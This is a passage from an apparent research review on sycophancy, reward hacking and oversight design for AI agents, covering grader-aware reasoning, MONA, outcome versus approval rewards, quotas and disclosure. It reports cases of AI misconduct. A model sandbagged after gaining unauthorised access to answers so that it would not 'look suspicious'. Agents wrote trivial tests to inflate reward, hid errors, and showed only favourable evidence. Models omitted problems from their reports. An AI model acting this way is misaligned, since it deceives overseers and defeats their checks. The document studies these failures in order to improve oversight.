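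Readers disagreed about what motive this revealed. One argued that the test works like an honest test, in which a model shows its motive by taking an offered reward. On this view, only a model that cares about reward on the current task would behave so openly. A model trying to influence which system the developers deploy, or one with a hidden long-term goal, would have more to lose by being caught.

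The reply was that the model often persuaded itself that nobody would catch it, or that its developers secretly wanted it to take the reward. It also hadn't had any safety training yet, so it had little reason to think such behaviour would count against it. Even a model with long-term goals might reasonably expect developers to overlook a trick with odd and even numbers. The reply's conclusion that the test can't identify the motive seems right. An honest test works only if the model believes the offer and understands what it would lose by accepting, and this model doubted nearly everything.

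### What developers have found in their own models

During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about graders that nobody had mentioned. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model gives three examples from tasks on simulated computers. In two of them, writing a social media post and setting up a query, the model's guesses about the grader mostly led it back to the user's instructions, so its behavior looks much like ordinary care.

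In the third, more worrying case, a user asked the model to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. The model considered whether the grader's clock might be set to an earlier date and how to satisfy that grader, without asking the user about the date. Anthropic concludes that the model at this stage prioritized appearing to succeed over succeeding, but it did not see clear cases of such open reasoning in the final model.

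Anthropic also looked for thoughts about graders that the model had not written down. It recorded the model's internal states at fifty random points in each of tens of thousands of training episodes. One program translated these states into short descriptions, and a Claude-based classifier judged whether each description was about grading. In about 5% of episodes, the model seemed to be considering a grader although neither the prompt nor its own writing had mentioned one. In about 0.5% of all episodes, including those whose prompts mentioned grading, it seemed to be adapting its behaviour to exploit the grader.

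Anthropic warns that these figures are imprecise, and they could be too low or too high. If the model thought about a grader at 1% of the points in an episode, fifty random samples would detect it only about 40% of the time, so the true rate could be well above 5%. But if one positive sample is enough to count an episode, a classifier that wrongly flagged one in a thousand samples would flag about 5% of episodes even if the model never thought about graders.

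*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes related criticisms of Anthropic's whole assessment. It argues that relying on written reasoning misses whatever the model does not write down, that Anthropic underestimates how often the model knows it is being tested, and that many of the evaluators are Claude models, which may share the same blind spots. Anthropic's study of internal states partly answers the first criticism, but the third still applies because the study's classifier was also a Claude model.

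Anthropic went further with Claude Fable 5 by changing its internal states. As Højmark and colleagues summarise the results, the model represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit, and the distinction grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the states associated with graders, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward. But Anthropic (2026) describes the effects as mostly superficial, involving habits of style and presentation that graders encourage. These effects are more like choosing between loops and comprehensions than choosing a repair that will fail.

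*Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* reports a larger effect in another model, Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers compared the model's internal states when it was told that grading would be automatic with its states when it was told that a human would evaluate it, then pushed the model along the difference. This changed how often it told falsehoods, hacked rewards and took violent actions in tests. The researchers are unsure how to interpret this. Pushing on a model's internal states can change more than the intended belief, and people may associate automatic grading with crude tasks for reasons unrelated to reward.

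In the clearest case of a model setting aside what it knew, Claude Mythos Preview gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Højmark and colleagues cite the case from Anthropic's card for the model. Nobody reran it with the overseer removed, but the quoted reason is in the model's own words. Unlike an ordinary panderer, the model was hiding how it had obtained its information.

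In another of Anthropic's tests, the model has to summarise the record of a coding job that went partly wrong, for a reader who probably doesn't know about the problems. Opus 4.8 left out important problems 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Mythos Preview. Some requests were neutral and others began by praising the work, but Anthropic gives only the combined rates, so we can't tell whether models leave out more when the reader already expects good news. The improvement does suggest that a model can reason about graders during training and still end up more honest than earlier models.

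### When the model already knows the answer

None of the experiments that changed a model's beliefs about its grader also gave the model evidence that the option the grader favoured would fail. Studies of sycophancy often provide such evidence. Researchers ask a model neutrally worded questions, keep those it answers correctly, and ask them again with a user's mistaken opinion added. If the model changes its answer, it apparently does so despite having the information to answer correctly.

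However, one correct answer is weak evidence that a model knows the answer. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random. If it is right on the first attempt, it will still be wrong on the second 20% of the time, even if it ignores the user. Researchers can allow for this by asking the neutral question several times and comparing the error rate with the one on the second attempt.

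Researchers also have to distinguish a model's wish for approval from its trust in the user. The models that Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested gave way to the user about as much when only a factual grader would see the answer. That could reflect trust, but it could also be a habit. If raters rewarded agreement during training, the models might keep agreeing with users no matter who would read the answer.

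Some coding agents in *XYEval* followed a user's diagnosis even though they had seen the flaw in it. This is stronger evidence that models can set aside what they know, but obedience could explain the behaviour as well as pandering could. To separate the two, researchers could take agents that had already found the flaw and finetune copies of them on opposite beliefs about whether graders reward following the user. If only one copy followed the bad diagnosis, neither ignorance nor ordinary obedience could explain the difference.

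### How a small preference becomes a strong habit

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia's formula, in which training weights each response by $e^{\beta r}$, also shows when raters will produce such a habit. Let $S$ equal 1 when a response agrees with the user's mistake and 0 when it doesn't. The share of agreeing responses then changes by

$$p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(S, e^{\beta r})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]},$$

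where the covariance and the average are over the model's responses before training. The denominator is always positive, so agreement becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive. When training is light, this reduces to a simple comparison of average rewards:

$$p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}} \approx \beta\, p_{\text{old}}(1-p_{\text{old}})\,(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{other}}).$$

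The rewards usually come from raters choosing between pairs of responses. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, if raters choose one response over another with probability $q$, the difference between the two rewards is $\ln[q/(1-q)]$. If raters choose an agreeable mistake over the correct answer 60% of the time, the mistake's reward is 0.41 higher, almost the same as the 0.4 difference between the naive engineer's scores for repairs A and B. A model that made this mistake 20% of the time before training would make it 65% of the time after training with $\beta = 5$.

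If the raters instead chose the correct answer 60% of the time, the same training would reduce agreement with the mistake from 20% to 3%. A modest change in what raters know or how carefully they check can therefore determine whether training greatly reduces or greatly increases sycophancy.

Stronger training can turn a decrease in agreeable mistakes into an increase. Suppose correct answers always earn 0.5, while agreeable mistakes earn 0.8 when the model phrases them persuasively, which it does half the time, and 0 otherwise. The mistakes earn less on average, 0.4, and with $\beta = 1$ their share falls slightly, from 20% to 19.6%. With $\beta = 5$, it rises to 36%, because strong training favours the highest-scoring responses, which are the persuasive mistakes. A developer who compared only average rewards would expect training to reduce the problem.

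The mathematics applies whether the model has learned the right answer or is guessing, so more agreement after training is not enough to show that the model is suppressing knowledge. A developer could check by asking the same questions neutrally before and after training. If the model still answers those correctly but agrees with users who are mistaken, it has kept the knowledge and learned not to use it. If its neutral answers have also worsened, training on the raters' opinions may have damaged the knowledge itself.

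## Rewarding predicted merit or observed results

Training on raters' opinions can teach an agent the raters' mistakes, so an obvious remedy is to reward observed results instead. If the engineer rewards the coding agent only when the bug is gone, the agent has a strong incentive to use its test, and its success rate rises from 70% to 80%. But the engineer has to check whether the bug is gone, and the agent may gain by interfering with that check. For instance, it could silence the error message or delete the failing test.

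The engineer could instead use *approval reward*, scoring each action by how useful it looks, regardless of how it turns out. The agent then gains nothing by faking a result. But the agent can earn reward only for what the engineer recognises as good, so an agent whose test points to B goes back to installing A.

### How MONA works

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, turns approval reward into a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high score for something its developer doesn't want by combining actions that would not have earned that score separately. In one of the paper's test environments, an agent can block a camera so that it later scores twice for a task it should do once.

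In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow. At step $i$ the agent learns to maximise

$$r_i + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\right],$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. This is how an agent can learn that blocking the camera now pays off later. MONA removes the sum and puts a forecast in its place:

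$$r^I_i + r^A_i.$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward for the step, and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps look worthwhile to the overseer.

The forecast must not depend on what the action led to. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah list things the overseer may use, including the agent's own explanation, a prediction market and thousands of hours of research. In replies to readers, they suggest that the overseer of a computer-using agent should also see the screen right after each action, to catch simple mistakes.

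A theorem in the paper identifies what a MONA agent can gain by influencing. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, an agent has a *control incentive* over something if the arrows lead from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts towards the action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent has this incentive over every later state and reward. A MONA agent has it only over the state immediately after the action and the two rewards for that step. It therefore gains nothing by setting up a future hack, but it still gains by making the overseer overrate its current action.

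MONA does not prevent pandering. Farquhar and colleagues say it cannot stop a chatbot from choosing an agreeable answer over a true one, because that choice takes only one step.

### An agent that writes its own tests

Their main coding experiment used 1,149 short Python problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. For each problem, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the share of those tests it passed, minus 0.002 for each character. Since the model could already program well, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve its performance.

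After about 500 training steps, the agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning was writing the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. That code passed every test and was eight characters shorter than code that sorted the list, which added 0.016 to the reward. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list.

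Both agents received the same feedback. The only difference was that in MONA the code's reward did not count towards the earlier step of writing the tests. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more reward, but the MONA agents did better on high-quality tests that neither group had seen.

The ordinary agent began testing a narrower range of inputs before the training scores clearly showed a problem. One task was to capitalise the first and last letters of every word. After 300 to 400 steps, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences.

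However, the reward didn't favour thorough tests. The MONA agent presumably wrote reasonable ones because it started with that habit and had no incentive to lose it. The experiment is good evidence that MONA can prevent training from removing a good habit, but it doesn't show that rewarding an agent according to an overseer's forecast can instil a better one.

### How good the forecast has to be

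In the camera environment, the agent moves around a small grid and should push one box into a hole, which earns 1 point. Farquhar and colleagues varied the quality of the forecast by calculating a perfect one from the prospects of an agent that behaved as intended, then adding random errors with a standard deviation of up to 0.9.

As the errors grew, fully short-sighted agents did the intended task less reliably. Letting an agent plan several steps ahead made up for this, and even with large errors some planning horizon gave strong performance without hacking. But agents that planned further ahead were also more likely to block the camera. A developer who doesn't know how many steps a hack would take can't be sure how far ahead to let the agent plan.

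Random errors are also easier to tolerate than the naive engineer's error, which always favours A. An agent can learn despite scores that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but more training on consistently biased scores only makes it follow the bias more closely.

Farquhar and colleagues tried basing the forecast on a trial run. A frozen copy of the model finished the task after the agent's action, and the copy's final score served as approval. The agents quickly learned to steer the copy, and multi-step hacking returned.

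They describe a range of ways to set approval. In the safest, the overseer approves only actions that would help the overseer's own plan. A less restrictive overseer, like the one in the main experiments, approves actions that look useful given that the agent will continue the task. In the least restrictive approach, the overseer lets the task run to the end and rewards the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Prediction markets fall in between, but traders who notice a hidden trick may correctly predict a high score, leading the overseer to reward a trick that nobody has explained.

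Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began to test this range with approval that a program learned from examples. In the original experiment's published results, the ordinary agent hacked 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never hacked and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Heath's best agent with learned approval also never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack, so the result is very weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

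### What the overseer cannot recognise

In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could produce such a move, because no human overseer would have approved it. They accept this limitation because a plan that overseers can't understand may also be a bad one that exploits a faulty reward. But they did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, in which developers could still mostly detect and correct reward hacking.

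The loss in the two-repair example can occur with an agent of ordinary ability, as long as it has a test result that the engineer hasn't seen. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval it receives accurately reflects what the expert could achieve from every situation. The engineer's approval doesn't meet that condition because it is the same whatever the test showed, and the agent only matches the engineer's 70%.

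Prat found that an agent may conform if the overseer sees its action as well as the result, and that in such cases the overseer does better to see only the result. In MONA, by contrast, the overseer judges the action without waiting for later results. The two recommendations start from different assumptions, so they conflict less than they seem to. In Prat's model, the result always shows whether the agent chose correctly, and the overseer knows nothing about the particular decision beyond the prior. MONA is for agents that might corrupt the results, and its overseer can study each proposal before scoring it.

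Prat mentions window dressing, a form of manipulation outside his model. Mutual funds had to disclose their holdings only at intervals, so a manager could rearrange them just before a disclosure date and change them back afterwards.

Rewarding approval sacrifices less performance when the overseer can learn more about a proposal. If the engineer could check the agent's test result before scoring, rewarding approval would also give 80%. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that inviting the agent to explain its action can make single-step hacking more likely, because a persuasive explanation earns approval even if it is false.

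### How often results must mislead

Random errors in reading results give the engineer little reason to prefer approval. Suppose the engineer misreads 30% of results, equally often for either repair and in either direction. An agent whose test points to B then expects a reward of 0.55 from installing B and 0.45 from installing A, so it still follows its test. It will do so as long as the engineer misreads fewer than half of all results, although training would need more examples to pick up the smaller difference in reward.

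Manipulation does far more damage. Suppose that in a share $m$ of tasks the agent can hide the bug so well that it appears fixed. Faking then earns a certain 1, while an honest repair earns at most 0.90, so the agent always fakes when it can. Let $q$ be the success rate of an agent that follows its test and $a$ the success rate under approval. A working repair is worth 1, an honest failure 0 and a faked result $-d$, where $d$ is the extra harm from believing that a live bug is gone. Approval is the better choice when

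$$q(1-m) - dm < a, \quad\text{or}\quad m > \frac{q-a}{q+d}.$$

With the 80% test and no extra harm, the break-even point is reached when the agent can fake results in 12.5% of tasks (0.10/0.80). Above that, the engineer does better with approval, assuming the engineer would recognise the fake as useless when asked to approve it.

| Test accuracy | Break-even, naive engineer, no extra harm | Break-even, naive engineer, a fake does as much harm as nine repairs do good | Break-even, rational engineer, no extra harm |
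|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% | 1.0% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 22.2% | 2.0% | 11.8% |
| 99% | 29.3% | 2.9% | 1.3% |

The effect of a better-informed agent depends on who gives the approval. A naive engineer's approval wastes the agent's better information, so rewarding results stays worthwhile even with more faking. With a rational engineer, rewarding approval already gains most of the benefit, so even a little faking makes it the better choice. If one hidden failure can do great harm, rewarding approval is better even when faking is very rare, whichever of these tests is used.

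The calculation also changes if the engineer catches some fakes and those earn nothing. An agent whose test points to A then stops faking once the engineer catches about 10% of fakes. An agent whose test points to B is less likely to succeed honestly, so it keeps faking until the engineer catches about 37%. Between those two rates, and with no extra harm, the break-even point rises from 12.5% to 42% of tasks. Above 37%, no agent fakes and rewarding results is always better.

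This supports Farquhar and colleagues' advice for the systems of the time, which was to monitor more closely for hacking before resorting to MONA. But the calculation assumes that the agent's skill at faking stays the same. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a capable agent trained against a monitor may learn to avoid detection rather than to behave, so a detection rate measured early in training could greatly overstate the rate later.

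### Results the overseer sees only in part

Observed results can also mislead when the overseer's checks miss some failures. Suppose the engineer notices every B that fails but misses a fixed share of the A's that fail. An agent whose test points to B still installs B as long as the engineer misses less than about 42% of failed A's. Above that share, the agent always installs A, and its success rate falls to 70%, the same as under approval.

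Missing failures of B is less likely to change the agent's behaviour, but the outcome is worse if it does. The agent starts installing B against its test result only when the engineer misses more than 89% of failed B's. It then installs B every time and succeeds in 30% of cases. Rewarding observed results can therefore lead to worse outcomes than rewarding approval, even when the agent doesn't tamper with anything.

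Lang and colleagues, whose installation agent hid its error messages, asked whether a developer could correct for what the rater can't see. Ordinary training treats a rating as a judgement of everything the agent did. They instead inferred what the rater valued by modelling what the rater saw and believed. In one of their examples, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but a suspicious rater takes the silence to mean that the agent skipped the installation. Ordinary training produced an agent that printed long logs, which the rater disliked reading, while training that accounted for the rater's suspicion produced one that installed the software without the logs.

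This correction led to the best behaviour in three of four small simulated cases, while ordinary training never did. In the fourth, the agent still hid its errors. When an installation succeeds, the rater sees the same thing whether or not the agent had arranged to hide errors, so the ratings contain no information about how much the rater would mind the hiding. Lang and colleagues found the same gap in one of the three successes and attributed that success to luck. More ratings of the same kind would not help, but the developer could add expensive checks of everything the agent did. With a rational engineer in the two-repair example, such checks would have to determine just over half of the scores.

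*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests a simpler change, which is to train the reward model only on what the rater saw. This is meant for cases where the rater understands the visible evidence as well as the reward model does. A reward model trained on the full record would learn to score the hidden parts as though the rater had approved of them. In theory, one trained only on the visible parts could learn what the rater values and then use that to score the full record, including errors the rater didn't see.

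What the rater saw earlier can matter too. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) points out that a reward model which considers only the current observation cannot distinguish situations that look alike but have different histories. It proposes estimating what is probably true from the whole history and scoring that estimate. The gain depends on accurate estimates and enough ratings. An agent that could corrupt the history would presumably corrupt the estimates too.

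### Waiting before scoring

An overseer who can't yet see the whole result can sometimes wait to see more of it. Suppose a wrong repair seems to work at first, but the bug has a 20% chance of coming back each week until it does. The naive engineer waits, then gives zero to any repair that has failed and scores any other by the updated probability that it is right, starting from the usual 70% for A.

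If the overseer waits six weeks before giving a reward, an agent whose test points to B still expects more reward from installing A (0.48 versus 0.45), and its success rate stays at 70%. After seven weeks, when 79% of wrong repairs have failed, the agent expects more from B (0.48 versus 0.46), and its success rate rises to 80%.

The engineer's prior makes the wait this long. If every repair still working after one week earned one point, regardless of the engineer's opinion, B would lead by 0.93 to 0.87. An overseer who waits for results but still lets opinion affect the score may have to wait much longer for the agent to follow its evidence.

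Waiting for real outcomes slows training and can expose people to bad advice, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulate the outcomes in *RLHS*. They trained shopping chatbots that could see product details hidden from customers. A language model played the customer and chose a product. It rated one version of the chatbot immediately and the other after learning how the purchase turned out. The simulated outcome of a purchase doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product, so the chatbot can't improve that outcome by describing the product more favourably.

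They then tested both versions on 200 people. Usefulness was −1 if someone bought a product that failed to meet their requirement and 0 if they bought nothing. Buying a suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
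| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average usefulness | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were almost equal, so a developer who relied on them would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. In one example, a customer needed an 8K screen. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely said that two of the products had one, while the other said that none did. But the later ratings could not show when advice had put someone off a suitable product, because people who bought nothing learned nothing more before their second rating. The engineer who never tries B likewise doesn't find out how B would have turned out.

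Farquhar and colleagues object that feedback based on outcomes, even simulated ones, can bring back multi-step hacking, as it did when their agents learned to steer the frozen copy. Liang and colleagues' chatbot can also steer the simulated customer towards a product, but it cannot change whether the product has an 8K screen. Liang and colleagues' method should therefore work best when the outcome depends on facts the agent cannot change. They acknowledge that longer, multi-stage processes would need more elaborate simulations. If the agent can shape the evidence, waiting for results gives it more time to do so.

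## Quotas, disclosed evidence and limits on choice

An overseer who can't wait for trustworthy results can still weaken an agent's incentive to pander. The agent in the two-repair example panders because it has evidence the engineer lacks, knows which repair the engineer favours, and earns more by installing that repair. An oversight design can weaken the incentive by changing any one of these conditions.

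### Fixing the number of As and Bs

Suppose the engineer gives the agent 100 two-repair tasks at once and requires exactly 62 As and 38 Bs, the numbers the agent's tests should produce on average. The naive engineer still scores A at 0.7 and B at 0.3, but every permitted set of answers earns the same total of 54.8. If the agent changes a B to an A on one task, it has to change an A to a B on another. This swap leaves the score unchanged and, if both original choices followed the tests, results in 1.07 fewer working repairs on average. An agent that gives any weight to results will therefore follow its tests and get about 80 repairs right instead of 70.

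The quota breaks the link between popularity and reward, and the engineer doesn't need to know how much the agent wants approval. Bergemann, Gan and Li (2026), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, show when this is the best rule an overseer can adopt. In their model, the agent decides what evidence to supply and the overseer acts on it. The agent's payoff from action $a$ when the facts are $\omega$ is

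$$v(a,\omega) = u(a,\omega) + v_B(a),$$

where $u$ is the overseer's own payoff and $v_B$ is a bias that depends only on the action. If a quota fixes the share $q(a)$ of each action, the bias always adds up to $\sum_a q(a)\,v_B(a)$, whatever evidence the agent supplies. The agent can then improve its payoff only by improving $u$.

Bergemann and colleagues assume that the overseer knows neither the agent's bias nor what evidence the agent could supply. They judge each rule by its worst-case *regret*, the gap between what the overseer gets and what a fully informed overseer could have got. An overseer who acts on whatever evidence the agent supplies may get no benefit from it, because an agent that badly wants A can withhold evidence. Threatening to punish any agent that doesn't use the best available test works only if the overseer knows which tests the agent can run. A quota minimises the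 worst-case regret because any rule that lets the number of Bs vary with the evidence gives some biased agent a reason to supply less evidence.

For the two repairs, the formulas imply that an engineer who knows nothing about the agent's test should require 22 or 23 Bs in every 100. The worst-case loss is then about 9 repairs, compared with 30 if the engineer acts on whatever evidence arrives. But if the test is in fact 80% accurate, this quota reduces the number of repairs the agent gets right from 80 to about 76.

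A badly chosen quota can do more harm than pandering. The table covers a case in which 38 of the 100 tests point to B and the agent does its best within the quota.

| Bs required | Repairs that work |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70 |
| 20 | 75 |
| 38 | 80 |
| 50 | 70 |
| 60 | 62 |

Requiring too few Bs does less harm than requiring too many, because each missing B makes the agent ignore a test result that is right only 63% of the time, while each surplus B makes it ignore one that is right 90% of the time. The number of tests pointing to B also varies between batches, which lowers the average under the 38-B quota to about 78, though the proportional loss is smaller in larger batches.

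A quota can fail even when it sets the right numbers of As and Bs. An agent that cares only about its score has no reason to use the Bs on the right bugs, and if it assigned them at random, only 55 repairs would work. The agent's bias may also vary between tasks. If the engineer strongly favours A on some bugs and only mildly on others, the agent can raise its score by using its Bs where the engineer minds least. When the bias can depend on the facts in any way, Bergemann and colleagues find that the best rule is still a quota, but one based only on evidence the overseer is certain to get. If the engineer is not certain to get any, the quota is 100 As. They suggest that their main assumption suits generative AI agents whose training rewards the style of their output rather than its fit with the facts.

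### Evidence the engineer can check

An authentic test log removes the agent's information advantage, because an engineer who sees that the test pointed to B will put B's chances at 0.63, just as the agent does. However, the engineer has to spend time reading and authenticating the log.

But a genuine log can still mislead if the agent chooses which one to show. Suppose it runs five independent tests, each 80% accurate, and shows the engineer a log that favors A whenever it has one. This lets it install A in 90% of cases. An engineer who thinks there was only one test will put A's chances at 0.90, when they are 0.78. The agent succeeds 80% of the time, but following the majority of its five tests would have raised that to 94%. The engineer therefore needs a record of every test, kept where the agent can't edit it.

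AI agents that analyse data can be selective in the same way. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave agents opposing prior beliefs and had them answer the same questions from the same data. The agents often reached opposing conclusions, and a reader would have struggled to detect the selective analysis from the final report.

An overseer can try to prevent this by setting the standard of evidence in advance. Chang Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, asked agents to look for patterns that could help forecast simulated investment returns. Some of the data contained no such pattern. In one version, Liu added a one-sentence instruction to claim success only if the evidence passed a 5% significance test that allowed for every specification the agents had tried.

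| Agent | False claims, no rule | False claims, with rule | Real patterns detected, no rule | Real patterns detected, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

The rule nearly eliminated false claims, but the two GPT models became far too cautious. A conventional statistical test with a false-alarm rate of 1% would still have detected about 25% of the real patterns.

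### Explanations that persuade

An explanation is weaker evidence than a log because the agent writes it. Training that rewards approval also rewards any wording that wins approval, whether or not the explanation is true. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Danry and colleagues that deliberately misleading explanations can persuade people more than accurate ones. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports a similar weakness in AI judges.

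Explanations that point to specific evidence seem safer than abstract summaries. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people received explanations that quoted the relevant evidence and described how it supported the AI's verdict. They did not rely on wrong advice more than people who received no explanation. Earlier studies found that more abstract summaries could persuade people to accept wrong conclusions. But an agent could still quote evidence selectively or out of context.

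In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li (2026) randomly varied whether AI judges saw a coding agent's closing message along with its work. Seeing the message did not, on average, make three judges accept more failed repairs. However, judges accepted failed repairs more often when they came from more capable agents, even after Li allowed for differences between tasks. A more capable agent's mistakes may look more like good work, in which case withholding the message would not help.

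### When the evaluator sees the reasons

Disclosure can also backfire when the person using the evidence worries about their own reputation. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues) models a decision maker, such as a doctor, who gets advice from an AI while an evaluator judges the doctor's ability. Here the doctor is the agent, and the AI only provides information.

Suppose the doctor finds no disease and the AI disagrees. The AI may have noticed something the doctor missed, or both may have seen the same features and disagreed about which one matters. The doctor can tell which happened if the AI is *interpretable*, but otherwise sees only its recommendation.

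Highly skilled doctors in this model always know which feature matters, so they rightly reject the AI's advice when it has only interpreted the same features differently. Less skilled doctors would often do better to follow it. But if the evaluator can see the AI's reasons, following the advice would reveal that they are less skilled, so they reject it too. Suppose the AI picks the right feature 80% of the time and a less skilled doctor picks it 60% of the time. If the features favour neither side, the AI is right in 73% of their disagreements, so a doctor who rejects its advice in order to look skilled is right in only 27%.

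If the AI hides its reasons, even a highly skilled doctor may have missed something the AI took into account. Under Li and colleagues' assumptions, highly skilled doctors therefore follow the AI, and less skilled doctors can follow it too without harming their reputations. Overall accuracy improves if few enough doctors are highly skilled, but the highly skilled ones will follow some advice they would have been right to reject.

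If the doctor wants only to be right and can't gather more evidence, hiding the AI's reasons can only make decisions worse. Even an AI that agrees with the doctor may have seen something that should change the doctor's mind. But if the doctor could order another test at some cost, hiding the reasons can make that test more worthwhile, which sometimes improves decisions. Showing the evaluator the correct answer afterwards can make less skilled doctors more willing to follow good advice, but not if they care almost entirely about reputation.

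Prat's factory owner did better by not seeing the inspector's decisions. Li and colleagues find that letting doctors consult the AI privately can improve accuracy, because the doctor gets the AI's reasons while the evaluator sees only the final decision. An organisation could likewise give test logs to the engineer who chooses a repair but not to the manager who evaluates that engineer.

### Taking away the safe choice

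The agents so far have not had to gather their own information. In *Constraining to Motivate*, Liqun Liu asks how to make an official gather information when the official could safely make a popular choice without it. The official can keep the status quo or make a moderate or radical reform. Some officials share their superior's aims, while others always want as little change as possible. The superior sees only the choice and then decides whether to keep the official.

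To put numbers on this, place the three options at 0, 1 and 3, and let the cost of a wrong choice be the square of its distance from the right one. The moderate reform is right 60% of the time and each of the others 20%. Keeping the job is worth 3. Liu's model then gives the most that an aligned official would pay to learn which option is right:

| Options allowed | Most the official would pay |
|---|---|
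| All three | 0.8 |
| Moderate and radical | 1.4 |
| Status quo and radical | 1.2 |
| Status quo and moderate | 0 |

With all three options available, an official who learns nothing chooses the moderate reform and keeps the job. Learning that the status quo is right doesn't help, because choosing it makes the official look misaligned and leads to dismissal. Information helps only in the 20% of cases where the radical reform is right. In those cases it avoids a loss of 4, so it is worth 0.8 on average. It would be worth 1.0 to an official with a secure job, who could also act on the news that the status quo was right.

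Removing the status quo as an option makes the moderate reform the smallest change available. Misaligned officials now choose it, so the superior has good reason to dismiss anyone who does. An uninformed official gets an average payoff of −1.0 by choosing the moderate reform and losing the job, or −1.2 by choosing the radical reform and keeping it. An informed official chooses the radical reform only when it is right, and averages 0.4 before any deduction for acquiring the information. The information is therefore worth 1.4 compared with the better of the two uninformed choices.

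Removing the radical reform instead leaves the moderate one safe and takes away the option that made information valuable. Liu concludes that a restriction works only if it makes the uninformed official's usual choice unavailable or unsafe.

Even the right restriction may have no effect, because if information costs between 0.8 and 1.4, there is still an equilibrium in which every official chooses the moderate reform, learns nothing and keeps the job. The superior is then no worse off than with all three options. With more than three options, officials may choose larger reforms than they should to look committed, and the restriction can do harm. The restriction also prevents officials from choosing the status quo when that is right.

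The mechanism depends on the overseer changing their opinion of the remaining choices. A fixed reward model would give those choices the same scores as before. If a developer removed the repair with the highest score, an agent that aimed only for a high score would switch to the repair with the next highest score without running any more tests.

### Hiding the overseer's opinion

An agent can cater to the engineer's opinion only if it can guess what that opinion is. Suppose the agent values a point of score as much as a working repair, and its test has pointed to B. It will follow the test unless it is more than about 83% sure that the engineer favours A. But hiding the opinion does little to prevent catering if the agent can work out that the engineer favours A. It probably can in the two-repair example, because it starts with the same information as the engineer.

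Small hints about what the overseer expects can have large effects. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a finding by Dubois and colleagues that sycophancy increases as users move from asking a question to stating a view to expressing conviction. Chang Liu gave agents identical simulated returns, either with no comment or with one sentence about whether earlier research suggested that forecasting would work. The table shows how often the agents concluded that their model would beat a simple benchmark.

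| Agent | Sceptical sentence | No sentence | Optimistic sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

Some of this movement may be reasonable, since earlier research is evidence. But an overseer who wants to know what the new data show could leave the sentence out and combine the agent's finding with earlier research afterwards. Similarly, the engineer could ask only for the test result and then apply the 70% prior. Hiding an opinion has a bigger downside when it rests on evidence the agent needs for its work, such as the crash log that only the engineer could read. In that case, the engineer should share the log but not the diagnosis.

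Telling a model to ignore an opinion works less well than hiding the opinion from it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked two older models to take sides in 60 disputes, always including both accounts and varying which one was the user's. GPT-4.1 favoured the user by an average of 9.3 on a log-odds scale, where zero means no favouritism. When they told it not to be sycophantic, it overcorrected and favoured the other party by 5.9.

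It worked better to show each model the answer of a copy of itself that hadn't known which side was the user's. But GPT-4.1 still accepted the copy's answer more often when it favoured the user (83% of the time) than when it didn't (76%). An overseer could avoid this remaining bias by using the copy's answer directly.

### More than one evaluator

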